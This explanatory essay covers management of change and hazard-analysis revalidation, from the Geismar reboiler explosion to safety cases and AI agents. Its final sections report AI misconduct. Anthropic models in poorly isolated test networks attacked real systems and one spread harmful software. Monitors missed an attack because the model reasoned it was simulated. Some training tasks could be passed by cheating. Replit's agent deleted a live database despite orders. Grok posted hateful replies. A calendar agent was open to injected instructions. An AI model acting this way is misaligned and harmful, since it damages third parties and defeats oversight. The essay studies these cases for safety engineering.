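According to the CSB, Williams began its change review on 2 March 2001, after the plant had restarted. Department managers filled in a checklist of "yes", "no" or "n/a" questions, answering that the valves did not need to be sealed open, that the existing operating procedures were adequate, and that the change did not need a PHA. The startup procedure for reboilers dated from 1996 and assumed that the process fluid was inside the tubes, but in these two reboilers it was outside them. In the pre-startup review, staff had left the PHA question blank.

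Four later studies could have corrected the mistake:

| Year | Study | Conclusion about the reboilers | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | PHA | Closing the valves by mistake would cause a minor upset | The team missed the danger of excess pressure |
| 2006 | PHA | Pressure relief might be inadequate; consider locking open at least one valve on each reboiler | Staff sealed open a valve only on the running reboiler |
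| 2008 | Outside firm's relief-valve study | The reboilers lacked protection unless the valves were sealed open | Williams relied on the action from 2006 |
| 2011 | PHA | Valves on both reboilers were sealed open | The team trusted the company's records and did not check the equipment |

The 2006 team found the hazard, but its leader wrongly believed that both reboilers ran at the same time. Keeping a valve open on each would have been normal if they had, but one was on standby, and it was unusual to leave an idle vessel open to the process and full of flammable liquid. The CSB thinks this probably explains why staff sealed the valve open only on the running reboiler. Williams marked the action complete in January 2010 without a change review for the seal, and so missed another chance to notice the error.

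In May 2012, the employee responsible for engineering records saw that the official list of seals covered only the running reboiler and added a note to the drawing to reflect this. Management then closed the 2011 team's recommendation. The drawing now matched the plant but the hazard analysis did not, and nobody asked which of the two was right.

By 13 June 2013, the standby reboiler had been offline for 16 months. Liquid propane had got into it, perhaps through a valve that leaked or that someone had opened by mistake. A supervisor investigating poor water flow probably opened its hot-water valves. The propane heated up and expanded but had no outlet, and about three minutes later the reboiler burst. The explosion and fire killed two employees, and 167 people, all but three of them contractors, reported injuries. An expansion project had brought about 800 contractors to a plant with about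 110 employees, which greatly increased the number of people an explosion could hurt.

Williams did PHAs in 2001, 2006 and 2011, so a schedule alone was not enough. In the formula, *d* has to include repairing the hazard as well as discovering it. The false record of a completed repair also made the hazard harder to find at the next revalidation, which contradicts the assumption that earlier revalidations make no difference. Someone who took the 2011 PHA to the reboilers could have seen that the standby unit's valves were closed.

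The choice of safeguard made the error easier to make. A relief valve on each reboiler would have worked whichever one was running. The CSB quotes CCPS figures that give a relief valve a 1% chance of failing when needed and a seal a 10% chance, and even the 10% applies only if someone has fitted the seal. Williams installed relief valves on both reboilers after the accident.

### Gradual drift

The valves at Geismar were part of a single $270,000 project that also covered four other heat exchangers. Drift, which may consist of hundreds of small adjustments, is harder to find.

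*Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), an influential paper by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, describes how two pressures tend to move everyday practice towards the limit of what is safe. Managers push work away from financial failure, and workers look for ways to reduce their effort. People have trouble seeing the limit because a well-protected plant has several safeguards against each accident. Skipping one usually has no visible effect, so an uneventful year looks like evidence that the shortcut is harmless. But it may be harmless only because other people have kept the remaining safeguards in good order.

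Rasmussen argued that accidents such as Flixborough, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Zeebrugge ferry disaster came from organizations moving systematically toward an accident under cost pressure, rather than from independent failures that happened to coincide. His account explains Flixborough better than the Court's appeal to coincidence.

The theory is difficult to test, though. After an accident, an investigator can usually find small steps that led to it. Plants that took similar steps without an accident get much less attention, so nobody knows how often drift ends in disaster. The theory also only partly fits Geismar. The CSB found that Williams sometimes began work on a change before approving the review, which looks like drift. That habit may help explain why the reviews were weak, but the hazard came from a deliberate modification.

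Suppose the low-flow shut-off on the kerosene refinery's furnace fails without warning about once in ten years, and staff test it every six months. A failure goes undetected for three months on average, so the shut-off is out of action about 2.5% of the time. If staff keep postponing the test because the plant is busy, until the usual interval is a year, that figure doubles to 5%. Nobody would file a change form for a test that was three weeks late, and the hazard analysis would still list the shut-off as a safeguard.

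A revalidation team can catch this if it compares the study with what people actually do. The CCPS book directs teams to routine maintenance records, incident reports, audits and organisational changes that never went through the change procedure. In Chemical Processing's podcast *Revalidating Process Hazard Analysis*, Trish Kerin describes a "Delta HAZOP", which concentrates on creeping change. An operator who has worked the night shift for several years may be the best source, provided managers do not punish people for describing how the work is really done.

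### The 2024 US requirements and the proposal to remove them

The list of topics that a team has to cover also affects what it finds. EPA added to that list in 2024 for its own accident-prevention programme, which covers about 11,500 facilities. In February 2026 it proposed to remove most of the additions. EPA's *Fact Sheet* sets out the details. Those most relevant to hazard reviews and PHAs are:

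| Subject | 2024 rule | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Siting, natural hazards and emergency power | Added text on how to consider each | Remove the added text |
| Monitoring equipment | Needs backup power | Remove the requirement |
| Engineering standards | PHA must look for safety gaps between the standards the plant was built to and current ones | Remove the requirement |
| Safer technologies | Refineries and chemical manufacturers must evaluate them, and some must adopt practicable measures | Require an evaluation only for new processes that start up at least three years after the rule takes effect |
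| Rejected recommendations | Company must record its reasons for rejecting certain ones | Remove the requirement |
| Process safety information | Company must keep it up to date | Keep the requirement |

Comparing engineering standards is the most useful of these for revalidation because it catches hazards that engineers now understand better than when the plant was built. A team doing this in 2016 would have had to check a vessel like the Geismar reboiler against the stricter 2014 standard on pressure relief.

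EPA wants to bring its rule back into line with OSHA's and avoid duplication, and its case is reasonable on some points. OSHA's rule already requires PHAs to address siting. It also requires employers to determine and document that equipment is safe if it follows codes no longer in general use. But the second duty is part of compiling process safety information, and paragraph (e) does not require the revalidation team to repeat the check every five years.

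The agency's other argument is weaker. In its published proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), EPA describes burdens as unnecessary where no specific data show that the requirements have reduced accidents or would reduce them. But the 2024 rule was less than two years old when EPA announced the proposal. On a five-year cycle, most plants would not yet have revalidated a PHA under the rule, and some of its other provisions do not apply until May 2027. The lack of accident data is therefore weak evidence about whether the new topics help. EPA estimates savings of about $235 million to $242 million a year. Savings are easier to estimate than accidents prevented, but the decision needs both estimates.

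The requirements have also changed repeatedly. EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026) recounts that the agency issued new requirements in 2017, rescinded or modified some of them in 2019, restored many in 2024 and announced another reconsideration in March 2025. A company that followed each version might have had to revise its PHA template several times within two revalidation cycles.

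The comment period on the proposal closed on 10 April 2026. On 20 June, EPA's page about the proposal listed no final rule, but EPA had not updated the page since February. Until a final rule takes effect, the 2024 requirements remain in the regulations.

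## Recording the assumptions that a change can break

A change review begins when someone proposes a modification, and the next revalidation may be years away. In the meantime, changes from outside the plant can make the hazard analysis outdated. For example, a customer may send a different raw material, a supplier may deliver less often, or a contractor may bring hundreds of people onto the site. A company will catch more of these changes if it lists the assumptions behind its hazard analysis and gives each one a trigger, which is an event, threshold or date at which someone must re-examine the analysis.

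The MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2015) gives a method for doing this in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*. A leading indicator is a warning sign that appears before an accident. Many companies track general ones, such as the maintenance backlog, but Leveson argues that decades of work on these have brought little progress. She proposes basing each indicator on an assumption about the particular system. She borrowed the idea from assumption-based planning, which the research organisation RAND developed mainly for the US Army.

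### A check and an action for each assumption

Leveson's main example is TCAS II, a device that warns airline pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. Its designers assumed a maximum traffic density of 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, or about 24 aircraft within a radius of 5 nautical miles. They thought that traffic might reach this density by 1990 and would not exceed it for 20 years. If traffic did exceed it, many of the device's calculations would need redoing, even though the device had not changed.

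For every indicator, the company records the assumption, how and when someone will check it, and what to do if it has failed. It also makes someone responsible for the check. The kerosene refinery's list might include these invented entries:

| Assumption | Check | When | Action if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' dirty solvent contains almost no chlorides, which can crack some steels | Laboratory test | Every delivery | Reject the load; review the nodes it would have entered |
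| Nitrogen is always available to keep moist air out of the surge tank | Read the supply gauge | Every shift | Order more below 25%; shut down below 10% and test the oil for water before reheating |
| Staff test the furnace's low-flow shut-off every six months | Compare test records with the schedule | Monthly | Test within a week or shut the furnace down |
| No more than 15 people work within 50 metres of the furnace | Count the people on work permits | Before each contractor project | Move the work or redo the siting analysis |

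Choosing the action in advance is meant to make a warning harder to explain away. Two years before the 1984 gas release at Bhopal, an audit found many safety devices inoperable or inadequate, but Union Carbide, the plant's owner, did not make sure that anyone fixed them. Leveson suggests that someone independent of the project managers may need to do the checking and follow up on the results.

She also separates changes that a company can foresee from those it can't. New construction near the plant is foreseeable, so the company can decide in advance that such construction will trigger the ordinary management-of-change procedure. She calls this kind of trigger a signpost. The company has to catch unforeseeable changes through regular checks.

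The 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, shows how several assumptions behind a device can fail even when the device itself has not changed. The designers of TCAS, a collision avoidance system, expected pilots to follow it whenever it contradicted the air traffic controller. They relied on airlines to train pilots to do so, and the control centre was supposed to have two controllers on duty. According to Leveson, the centre had not kept to this staffing at night for some time, and the airline's training had long differed from what the designers assumed. Nobody seems to have been responsible for checking the training, or to have checked it. Whether pilots had disregarded TCAS on earlier flights is unknown, because nobody had collected that information. Checking staffing and training would have taken little effort, although it is much easier to identify the important assumptions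 after a collision than before one.

To find the assumptions beforehand, Leveson uses systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method she developed. An analyst draws the system as a set of controllers, human or automatic, that give instructions and receive feedback. For each instruction, the analyst asks whether it could be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. The analyst then works out why that might happen. For the kerosene refinery's instruction to open the gas valve, the analyst would record the assumption that a cool column means the furnace should burn more gas, which is wrong when the oil has stopped flowing.

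This produces more assumptions than anyone could check every day. Leveson advises against ranking them by estimated probability, because accident investigations often find that engineers had identified the hazard and dismissed it as too unlikely. For the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries, the assumed rate was one event in 10 million flight hours, but two happened in the first 52,000, which is about 385 times as often. She would ask only whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. A yes-or-no answer avoids false precision, but it still requires some judgement about likelihood. Leveson leaves out a meteorite hitting an aircraft, for example, although that is possible.

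The evidence for the method comes from a few case studies. Leveson documented the assumptions behind TCAS II without unreasonable effort, but she calls this an anecdote and says the method needs more careful evaluation. An early version, applied to a new safety organisation for NASA's Space Shuttle, produced a list of 250 risks, most of which did not need continual assessment. Before it lost the shuttle Columbia, NASA had been collecting 600 measurements a month, none of which helped to predict the accident.

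The nearest thing to a measurement is a trial by Dokas and colleagues of an extension of STPA at a drinking-water plant. Leveson reports that they identified 43 warning signs. The plant was already using only six of them, and its staff considered 14 important enough to add to their safety management system. The trial did not measure whether using the new signs prevented accidents.

### Tracing a change through a safety case

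When a check fails, someone has to work out which conclusions depended on the assumption. A safety case makes this easier. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and engineers often draw it as a diagram of claims, evidence and assumptions joined by links. Kelly and McDermid (2001), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, use these links to trace the effects of a change. In slightly simplified form, the procedure is:

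1. Mark the item that the change contradicts.
2. If it is a piece of evidence, mark the claims that rely on it directly. If it is an assumption, mark every claim made under it and everything that supports those claims.
3. Ask whether each marked claim still holds on the support that remains. If it does, write down why and stop following that path.
4. If it does not, mark the claims that rely on it and repeat step 3.
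5. Reopen the claims that failed, starting with the highest, and repair the argument beneath them.
6. Treat each repair as a new change and return to step 1.

Kelly and McDermid work through an example from a nuclear reactor's trip system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. These seven items form part of its safety case:

| Item | Type | What relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| The system responds in under 5 seconds | Claim | The wider case for the trip system |
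| The calculated worst case is 2.7 seconds | Claim | The 5-second claim |
| The slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds | Claim | The 5-second claim |
| The analysis found the slowest path through the code | Claim | The 2.7-second claim |
| Input and output delays are known | Claim | The 2.7-second claim |
| Timing analysis results | Evidence | The slowest-path claim |
| The assumed time for each computer instruction is correct | Assumption | The 2.7-second claim and its support |

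Suppose engineers discover a fault in the software tool that produced the timing results. They mark the results, then the slowest-path claim, which has no other support, and then the 2.7-second claim. The 5-second claim still holds because the tests never took more than 2.4 seconds, so they stop tracing there. The engineers correct the tool and repeat the analysis. If the new worst case is 2.9 seconds, they update the 2.7-second claim and leave the 5-second claim alone.

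Kelly and McDermid's full rules would also mark the claim about input and output delays, because it supports a figure that is now in doubt. An engineer could quickly dismiss that mark, since the fault had nothing to do with those delays. The rules are designed to mark too much, and the engineer then decides what the change has really affected. Kelly and McDermid advise recording the reasons for each "no impact" decision, much as the US nuclear rule requires for changes that need no licence amendment.

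Two features of the argument limited the damage. It has a margin between 2.4 and 5 seconds, which Kelly and McDermid compare to a car's "crumple zone", and it uses both calculation and testing, so a fault in one does not undermine the other. But the slowest response observed in the tests is weaker evidence than a sound calculation of the worst case. Kelly and McDermid accept that leaving the calculation unrepaired would weaken the argument.

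### Assumptions and links that are missing

Jaradat, Graydon and Bate (2014) warn in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* that a change in design, operation or surroundings can invalidate evidence without this being obvious. The engineers in the same example could miss such evidence. Suppose the original processor is no longer on sale and the operator fits a slower one. The assumption about instruction times fails, so the engineers mark the 2.7-second claim and everything beneath it. Then they reach the 5-second claim, see the test result of 2.4 seconds and stop.

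They should not have stopped, because the tests used the old processor. If the new one makes every step take two and a half times as long, the response that took 2.4 seconds will take 6. The diagram should also have linked the test claim to the assumption that the plant uses the same processor as the tests. With that link, both supports would have failed and the engineers would have reopened the 5-second claim. The fault in the tool did not affect both the calculation and the tests, but a change of processor could.

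Kelly and McDermid acknowledge this weakness. Their reading and discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce, which funded the work, suggested that many safety cases leave assumptions unstated. They support the method only with worked examples, not with a comparison of engineers who did and did not use it.

Later tools have solved only part of the problem. In *Safety Case Maintenance*, Cârlan, Gallina and Soima reviewed 65 papers from 2000 to 2020 that described 26 approaches. Most approaches flagged more items than a change had affected. Fifteen found only the items that a change touched directly, and only two could estimate the size of an effect. Cârlan and colleagues conclude that no approach handles a changed assumption about the system's surroundings, although they say one software platform offers some support. An engineer therefore has to check by hand every part of the safety argument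 that depends on the assumption. These counts describe what the tools can do in principle, and the review does not report how many hazards they caught or missed in use.

Links can also go out of date. Cârlan and colleagues cite an industrial survey which found that trace links change often throughout a system's life, because a change to one document tends to alter its links to others. Suppose the refinery moves its low-flow sensor to a different pipe but leaves the safety case linked to inspections of the old one. If an inspector later finds corrosion in the new pipe, the links won't show that it could affect the furnace shut-off. An outdated link may be worse than a missing one, because it gives engineers a reason to think the connection is already covered. A plant could reduce this risk by keeping each change file open until someone has updated the links as well as the drawings.

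All this takes time. Jaradat and Bate's *Systematic Maintenance of Safety Cases to Reduce Risk* describes safety cases as costly even to produce. Good figures for their upkeep are hard to find. Cârlan and colleagues quote an estimate that changing one line of code in an aircraft's electronics costs about $1 million and takes a year. That estimate comes from a software-security company's website and covers the whole change, not just the work on the safety case.

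Checking assumptions also takes ongoing work. A plant that checks 200 assumptions four times a year, at 15 minutes per check, needs 200 hours a year for it. If 1% of those 800 checks give a false warning, staff will investigate about eight false warnings. If two assumptions really fail in the same year, only about one warning in five will be genuine. Kelly and McDermid describe how a train driver who hears an alarm too often may learn to cancel it automatically, and an engineer could do the same with these warnings. Leveson therefore wants the list to contain no unnecessary checks.

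### Safety cases that respond to operating data

Engineers have traditionally written a safety case to get a system approved and have not expected to revise it often. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes the traditional view that if the argument has to be updated once the system is in service, it was invalid from the start. Kelly and McDermid argue, more realistically, that updates are almost inevitable because the first version relies on predictions about equipment and operators that nobody has yet observed.

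*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposes connecting a safety case's argument to data from the running system. If a claim depends on a part failing less than once in ten years, a monitor counts the failures, and too many reduce confidence in the claim and in everything that relies on it.

This works best for events that happen often. The refinery's low-flow shut-off fails about once in ten years. Even if that estimate is right, chance will produce three or more failures in about 8% of ten-year periods, so three failures would be only moderate evidence against it. At the same rate, a company with ten such furnaces would expect ten failures in ten years and, if failures are independent, would see twenty or more only about 0.3% of the time. Pooling data across sites therefore helps a lot, but only if the sites are similar.

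Practical applications "remain scarce", according to *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, a paper about robots that work alongside people. Denney, Pai and Habli illustrated their proposal with an aviation example, but Cârlan and colleagues found no tool for it and no demonstration of how to apply it. Other systems in their review updated a safety case while running, but only when certain configuration settings changed. In 2023, Denney and colleagues still described operational updates as ongoing work.

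### Traceable links for AI systems

AI researchers have begun to borrow these methods. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl and colleagues recommend safety cases for the most capable AI models and call for research on when and how developers should update them after deployment. Mylius (2025) partly addresses this in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, arguing that developers who build a safety case from an STPA can easily see which parts to revise after a change.

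The links follow the order of the analysis. The top claim, that the system is safe to deploy in a certain context, rests on claims that the developer has prevented each unacceptable loss. Those rest on claims about the hazards that could cause the loss. The levels below cover the instructions that keep each hazard under control, the ways each instruction could be unsafe, the scenarios that could make it unsafe, and the evidence that a safeguard deals with each scenario. When an incident disproves an assumption in a scenario, the developer can follow the links up from there.

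Suppose a shop's AI agent proposes refunds and an employee has to approve any above £100. The safety case assumes that the employee reads each request. At two minutes each, 20 requests a day take 40 minutes. Then a product recall raises the number to 300 a day, which would take ten hours. The model, its tools and its permissions haven't changed, but the employee can no longer read everything. The developer marks the assumption, the scenario in which an employee approves a bad refund without reading it, and the claim that a person stops bad refunds.

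If the payment system limits payouts to £2,000 a day, the claim that the shop cannot lose more than that still holds, and the tracing stops there. But 300 refunds of more than £100 each come to over £30,000, so the shop will soon want to raise the limit. The recall has broken one safeguard and given people a reason to weaken the other. The diagram would show this only if someone had linked both safeguards to the number of requests.

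Mylius argues for his claim about updating but did not test it. He applied STPA to one published scenario, but did not change the system and measure how long the revision took or how many affected claims it missed. He recommends a pilot study inside an AI company that would track the cost and count the new hazards found. As evidence that STPA is affordable, he cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects, and catching these at the design stage "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is encouraging, but the judgement was made in hindsight, concerns the reliability of Google's services, and covers the first analysis rather than the work of keeping it up to date.

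Cârlan and other colleagues have also proposed dynamic safety cases for frontier AI. The earlier review suggests that a demanding test for any such system is whether it can trace a changed assumption about the surroundings without engineers having to recheck the whole argument.

Mylius suggests that language models could do some of the work, because STPA divides it into small, well-defined tasks and leaves a record that people can check. He also cites Graydon and Lehman (2025), who concluded that using language models to write safety arguments should count as experimental until research shows that it works. To maintain the links, a developer could start with a narrower task, such as having a model suggest missing ones for an engineer to accept or reject. A wrong suggestion would waste some of the engineer's time, but a model that edited the links itself could remove one that engineers need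 to assess the next change.

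## What can change in an AI agent after its safety review

In the refund example, a surge in requests removed a safeguard even though no one had modified the agent. A design-time review treats many other things as fixed, from the model to the network. The company that runs the agent (the operator) controls some of these, while suppliers, users and the agent itself can change the rest.

### An office agent gains an email tool

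Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, describe an agent that resolves clashes in a calendar. It has one tool for listing events, one for updating them and one for sending email. Suppose an office starts with only the first two tools and lets the agent change nothing except the times of meetings. The reviewer approves it for three reasons:

- Its worst mistake is a wrong meeting time, which somebody can correct.
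- It has no way to pass on private details from the calendar.
- If an outsider hides a malicious instruction in an invitation, the agent can at most move some meetings.

A month later, staff complain that nobody tells them when a meeting moves, so the operator adds the email tool, which makes all three reasons wrong. In an example from Doshi and colleagues, a user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. This happens without an attacker and with every tool working correctly. The office also can't take back a sent email, and a hidden instruction in an invitation could now make the agent send information out.

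The hazard comes from combining the two tools, because the listing tool supplies the private detail and the email tool passes it on. Someone who reviewed only the new email tool would probably just check whether it sends messages to the right address. The reviewer therefore has to reopen the analysis of the listing tool, even though it hasn't changed, just as a HAZOP team would reopen the node upstream of a new pipe. Adding an eleventh tool to an agent creates ten new pairs to consider, and many more sequences of three or four tools.

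Doshi and colleagues propose finding such hazards with STPA and turning the results into rules that separate software enforces. One rule would stop private event details from reaching an email unless the user confirms. Another would require an email to every attendee after each update. They tested the rules on a mathematical model of the agent, using a program that searches every sequence of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found none when they were in place. The agent could still move a meeting and tell people about it under the rules.

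This guarantee is stronger than most design-time reviews can provide, but it covers only the tools in the model and depends on correct labels for private data. If the operator later adds a chat tool, someone must label it and rerun the search. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a working agent.

### Eight parts that a review takes as fixed

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, propose an inventory of everything that determines what an agent can do. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey about robots, has a similar list of changes that can invalidate a safety claim, including new users, new tasks and network changes. The table draws on both lists, and its last column describes invented changes to the office agent.

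| Part | Who can change it | Would the operator know? | Office agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The model's supplier or the operator | Only if the supplier announces it or the operator has fixed the version | A new version explains its reasons more fully in emails |
| System prompt (the agent's standing instructions) | The operator's staff, or software that assembles the prompt | Yes, if every edit goes through review | Someone adds "be friendly and give some context" |
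| Tools | The operator, or an outside company that runs the tool | Not necessarily | The email tool starts attaching the calendar entry |
| Credentials and permissions | Administrators and owners of connected accounts | Usually, if someone reads the logs | Access grows from one team's calendar to the whole company's |
| Memory and learned skills | The agent, its users, and anyone whose text it saves | Rarely, unless someone inspects the memory | The agent notes that a manager likes to know why meetings move |
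| Monitoring | The operator or a monitoring supplier | Perhaps not, because a broken monitor raises no alarms | An engineer stops logging emails to save storage |
| Users and tasks | Managers and users | Often not | The personnel department starts using it for disciplinary meetings |
| Network and data | Network staff, and anyone who can edit a page the agent reads | Usually not | A new firewall setting lets it read outside websites |

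Suppliers often sell a model under both a general name, which they can switch to a newer version, and a dated name, which refers to the same version until they retire it. Choosing the dated name gives the operator time to test a replacement, which matters because versions can differ a lot. The AI company Anthropic ran several of its models through the same simulated hacking exercise, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, was willing to in roughly 30%. An operator could not have known about this improvement from the version number.

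An agent's permissions can change while its model, code and software libraries stay the same. Dutta and Moharir call this "authority drift". An ordinary software inventory might show that the office agent includes an email library, but not whether it can send a message without approval. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report that experts ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among the security priorities they considered. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that could profit from its recommendations.

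Memory is the hardest part to fit into a change procedure because the agent changes it during normal work. Nobody could review every note before the agent saves it, but an operator could review what kinds of information the agent may keep and read a sample of its notes each month. Even a harmless-looking note, such as one saying that a manager prefers explanations, is worth finding because it makes the agent more likely to put a private reason in an email.

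A monitor can become outdated even if nobody changes it, because its effectiveness depends on the model it monitors. Anthropic tested new monitors on the records of real incidents in which its models had attacked outside systems. The monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the worst incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated and the attack as harmless. An operator who replaces the model therefore needs to retest the monitor.

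Dutta and Moharir also tested whether their inventory could reveal changes. They described 13 open-source agents in a standard file format and made 33 random changes to the files, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or switching off a log. A program that compared the old and new files identified all 33. The task was easy because the program only had to compare labelled entries. It would miss the change if an administrator widened the agent's real access without updating the file. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the method depends on accurate declarations, a weakness it shares with a plant's change forms.

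### How an agent differs from a plant

Much of the plant procedure also applies to AI agents: the operator needs a baseline, a way to recognise changes and a time limit on exceptions. If an administrator gives the office agent access to a director's calendar for a week to arrange a conference, then forgets to revoke it, that is the same mistake as leaving the temporary pressure transmitter on the pump for three years. It is easier to prevent in software because the administrator can set the access to expire automatically.

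The supplier of a model or a remote tool can alter an agent overnight, whereas a valve manufacturer can't alter a valve after a plant has fitted it. Nobody at the operator proposes the change or asks for a permit, so a procedure that begins with a change request may never start. The operator has to use a fixed version, get the supplier to agree to give notice of changes, or check for changes itself.

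Changes are also far more frequent, and can come faster than people can review them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing simulated tasks for training its models faster than its systems could check them. In April it froze all changes to these tasks for about a month, rebuilt the review process and required new approval for every task that staff had repaired. It flagged over 10% of the tasks in use for problems, including some that a model could pass by cheating. Some reviewers had dismissed real warnings as false alarms. These tasks were used in training, but an operator that changes a deployed agent's prompts and tools every day could also fall behind on reviews.

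The third difference concerns replacement in kind. Two valves that meet a good specification will behave alike in most respects that matter, but no comparable specification exists for a language model. Even the same model with the same instructions can act differently from one run to the next, because most systems choose words partly at random. In one of the Anthropic incidents, a model realised that its target was real and stopped, but when researchers restarted it from points in the recorded run, it carried on attacking in most cases. A single successful test is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe, or that it still behaves as it did before a change.

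Changes to an agent's prompt are much easier to study and undo than changes to a plant. An engineer can compare two versions of the prompt word by word, restore the old one exactly, and run the same situation a hundred times with a single line removed. Engineers can't recreate the conditions of a plant accident that exactly or that often.

### The Grok changes of 2025

Some public cases fit the comparison with management of change better than others. The failures of the chatbot Grok in May and July 2025 fit well, while those at Replit and Anthropic came mainly from a poor first review. These cases can't show which kind of failure is more common, because companies are more likely to explain a public scandal than a change that made an agent slightly worse.

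Grok belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI and replies to posts on his social network, X. On 14 May 2025, someone changed its system prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Users who asked about unrelated subjects then received replies about claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that someone had circumvented its review process for prompts. The company promised to publish its prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* also mentions an earlier unapproved prompt change, in February.

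This case most closely resembles a failure of change control at a plant. xAI had a procedure that covered the change, and somebody bypassed it. Such a bypass is easier to prevent in software, because a company can set up its systems so that no prompt takes effect without a second person's approval.

The July failure was harder to recognise as a prompt change. At about 11 pm on 7 July, xAI updated some code that ran before Grok's model received a post. According to the company's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update accidentally added a set of old instructions. Grok began to post antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and xAI disabled it after the update had been live for 16 hours. By experimenting with the instructions, engineers traced the behaviour mainly to three passages. These told Grok not to worry about offending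 people, to reply like a human and be engaging, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to add to the hate in hateful threads.

xAI said that it normally tests a new model by itself and then together with Grok's prompt and tools. Those tests could not vouch for a prompt that included the old instructions. The engineers who updated the code may have had no idea that they were changing the prompt, much as nobody at Flixborough thought of cooling water as a modification. Publishing the prompts after the May incident would not have helped if the code added the old lines afterwards. To catch this kind of change, an operator has to record the complete text that the model receives and compare it with the text that it tested.

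Another change may have contributed. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had updated Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI removed this line on 8 July, the day of the offensive posts, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI later blamed the old instructions. But both sets of instructions encouraged Grok to offend people, so they could have reinforced each other. Someone who reviewed each change separately might have approved both, as with the hotter oil, longer pipe and smaller tank at the kerosene refinery.

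A week later, xAI described two faults in its new model, Grok 4, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). When a user asked for its surname, the model searched the web and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". This time the data it could search had changed, apparently because of the company's own earlier failure. When a user asked for its opinion, the model searched for the opinions of xAI or Musk and followed them. This second fault did not require any change outside the model, so it looks like a gap in the first round of tests. xAI adjusted the prompts to address both faults, and those adjustments also needed testing.

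### The Replit database

Replit offers an agent that writes and runs software for its users. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology investor who was trying it out, reported on X that the agent had deleted his live database after he had told it to make no more changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that this was unacceptable and should never be possible. He announced that Replit was starting to automatically separate development databases, which programmers use to build and test software, from production databases, which hold live data.

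The public accounts include no late change that gave the agent access to the live data. It apparently had that access already, so a poor first review explains the accident better than a missed change. A reviewer could have found the hazard before anyone used the service by asking what would happen if the agent ran a destructive command in the wrong place.

Lemkin's order to stop changed only the agent's instructions. Its permissions still allowed it to delete everything. At a plant, a supervisor who wanted no one to use a pipe would tell the crew and also lock the valve.

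Management of change could have helped when the trial project started to hold data that somebody needed. A project becomes much more dangerous to work on at that point, so the agent's permissions should be reviewed. Having separate development and production databases creates a natural occasion for this review, because someone has to decide to move the software into production.

### Anthropic's open test environments

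Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills in simulated networks that are supposed to have no connection to the internet. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company disclosed that some of these networks had been connected all along because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments. Neither company knew, and the prompt told the models that they had no internet access. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. In one of the six, a model also published harmful software that ran on 15 real computers.

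The models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public versions, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without them. Anthropic acknowledges that this is safe only if the test environment is properly contained, but the containment it relied on did not exist.

The environment seems never to have matched its description, so a change review would have had no change to examine. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that someone confirmed the isolation and a later change broke it. The closer parallel is a plant's pre-startup check that the finished work matches the drawings. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation.

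It also now advises that a prompt should contain an instruction such as "You should not access the internet" instead of the statement "You do not have internet access". This distinction is useful for any agent because the instruction still applies after someone opens a connection, whereas the statement becomes false and may mislead the model about what is real.

A change of model did play a smaller part. Anthropic had started running cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025, with a much earlier model. An open connection is less dangerous when the model is too weak to exploit it, so the same mistake became more dangerous with each more capable model. Anthropic concedes that tests with only fictional targets may have looked low-risk, and that it has to reconsider such threats as models improve. When a new model arrived, someone should have asked what would happen if the isolation failed.

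The mismatch lasted for months. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident the company had disclosed dated from April and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI had reported a similar failure. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months. As with the closed valves at Geismar, nobody had compared the reassuring written description with the equipment.

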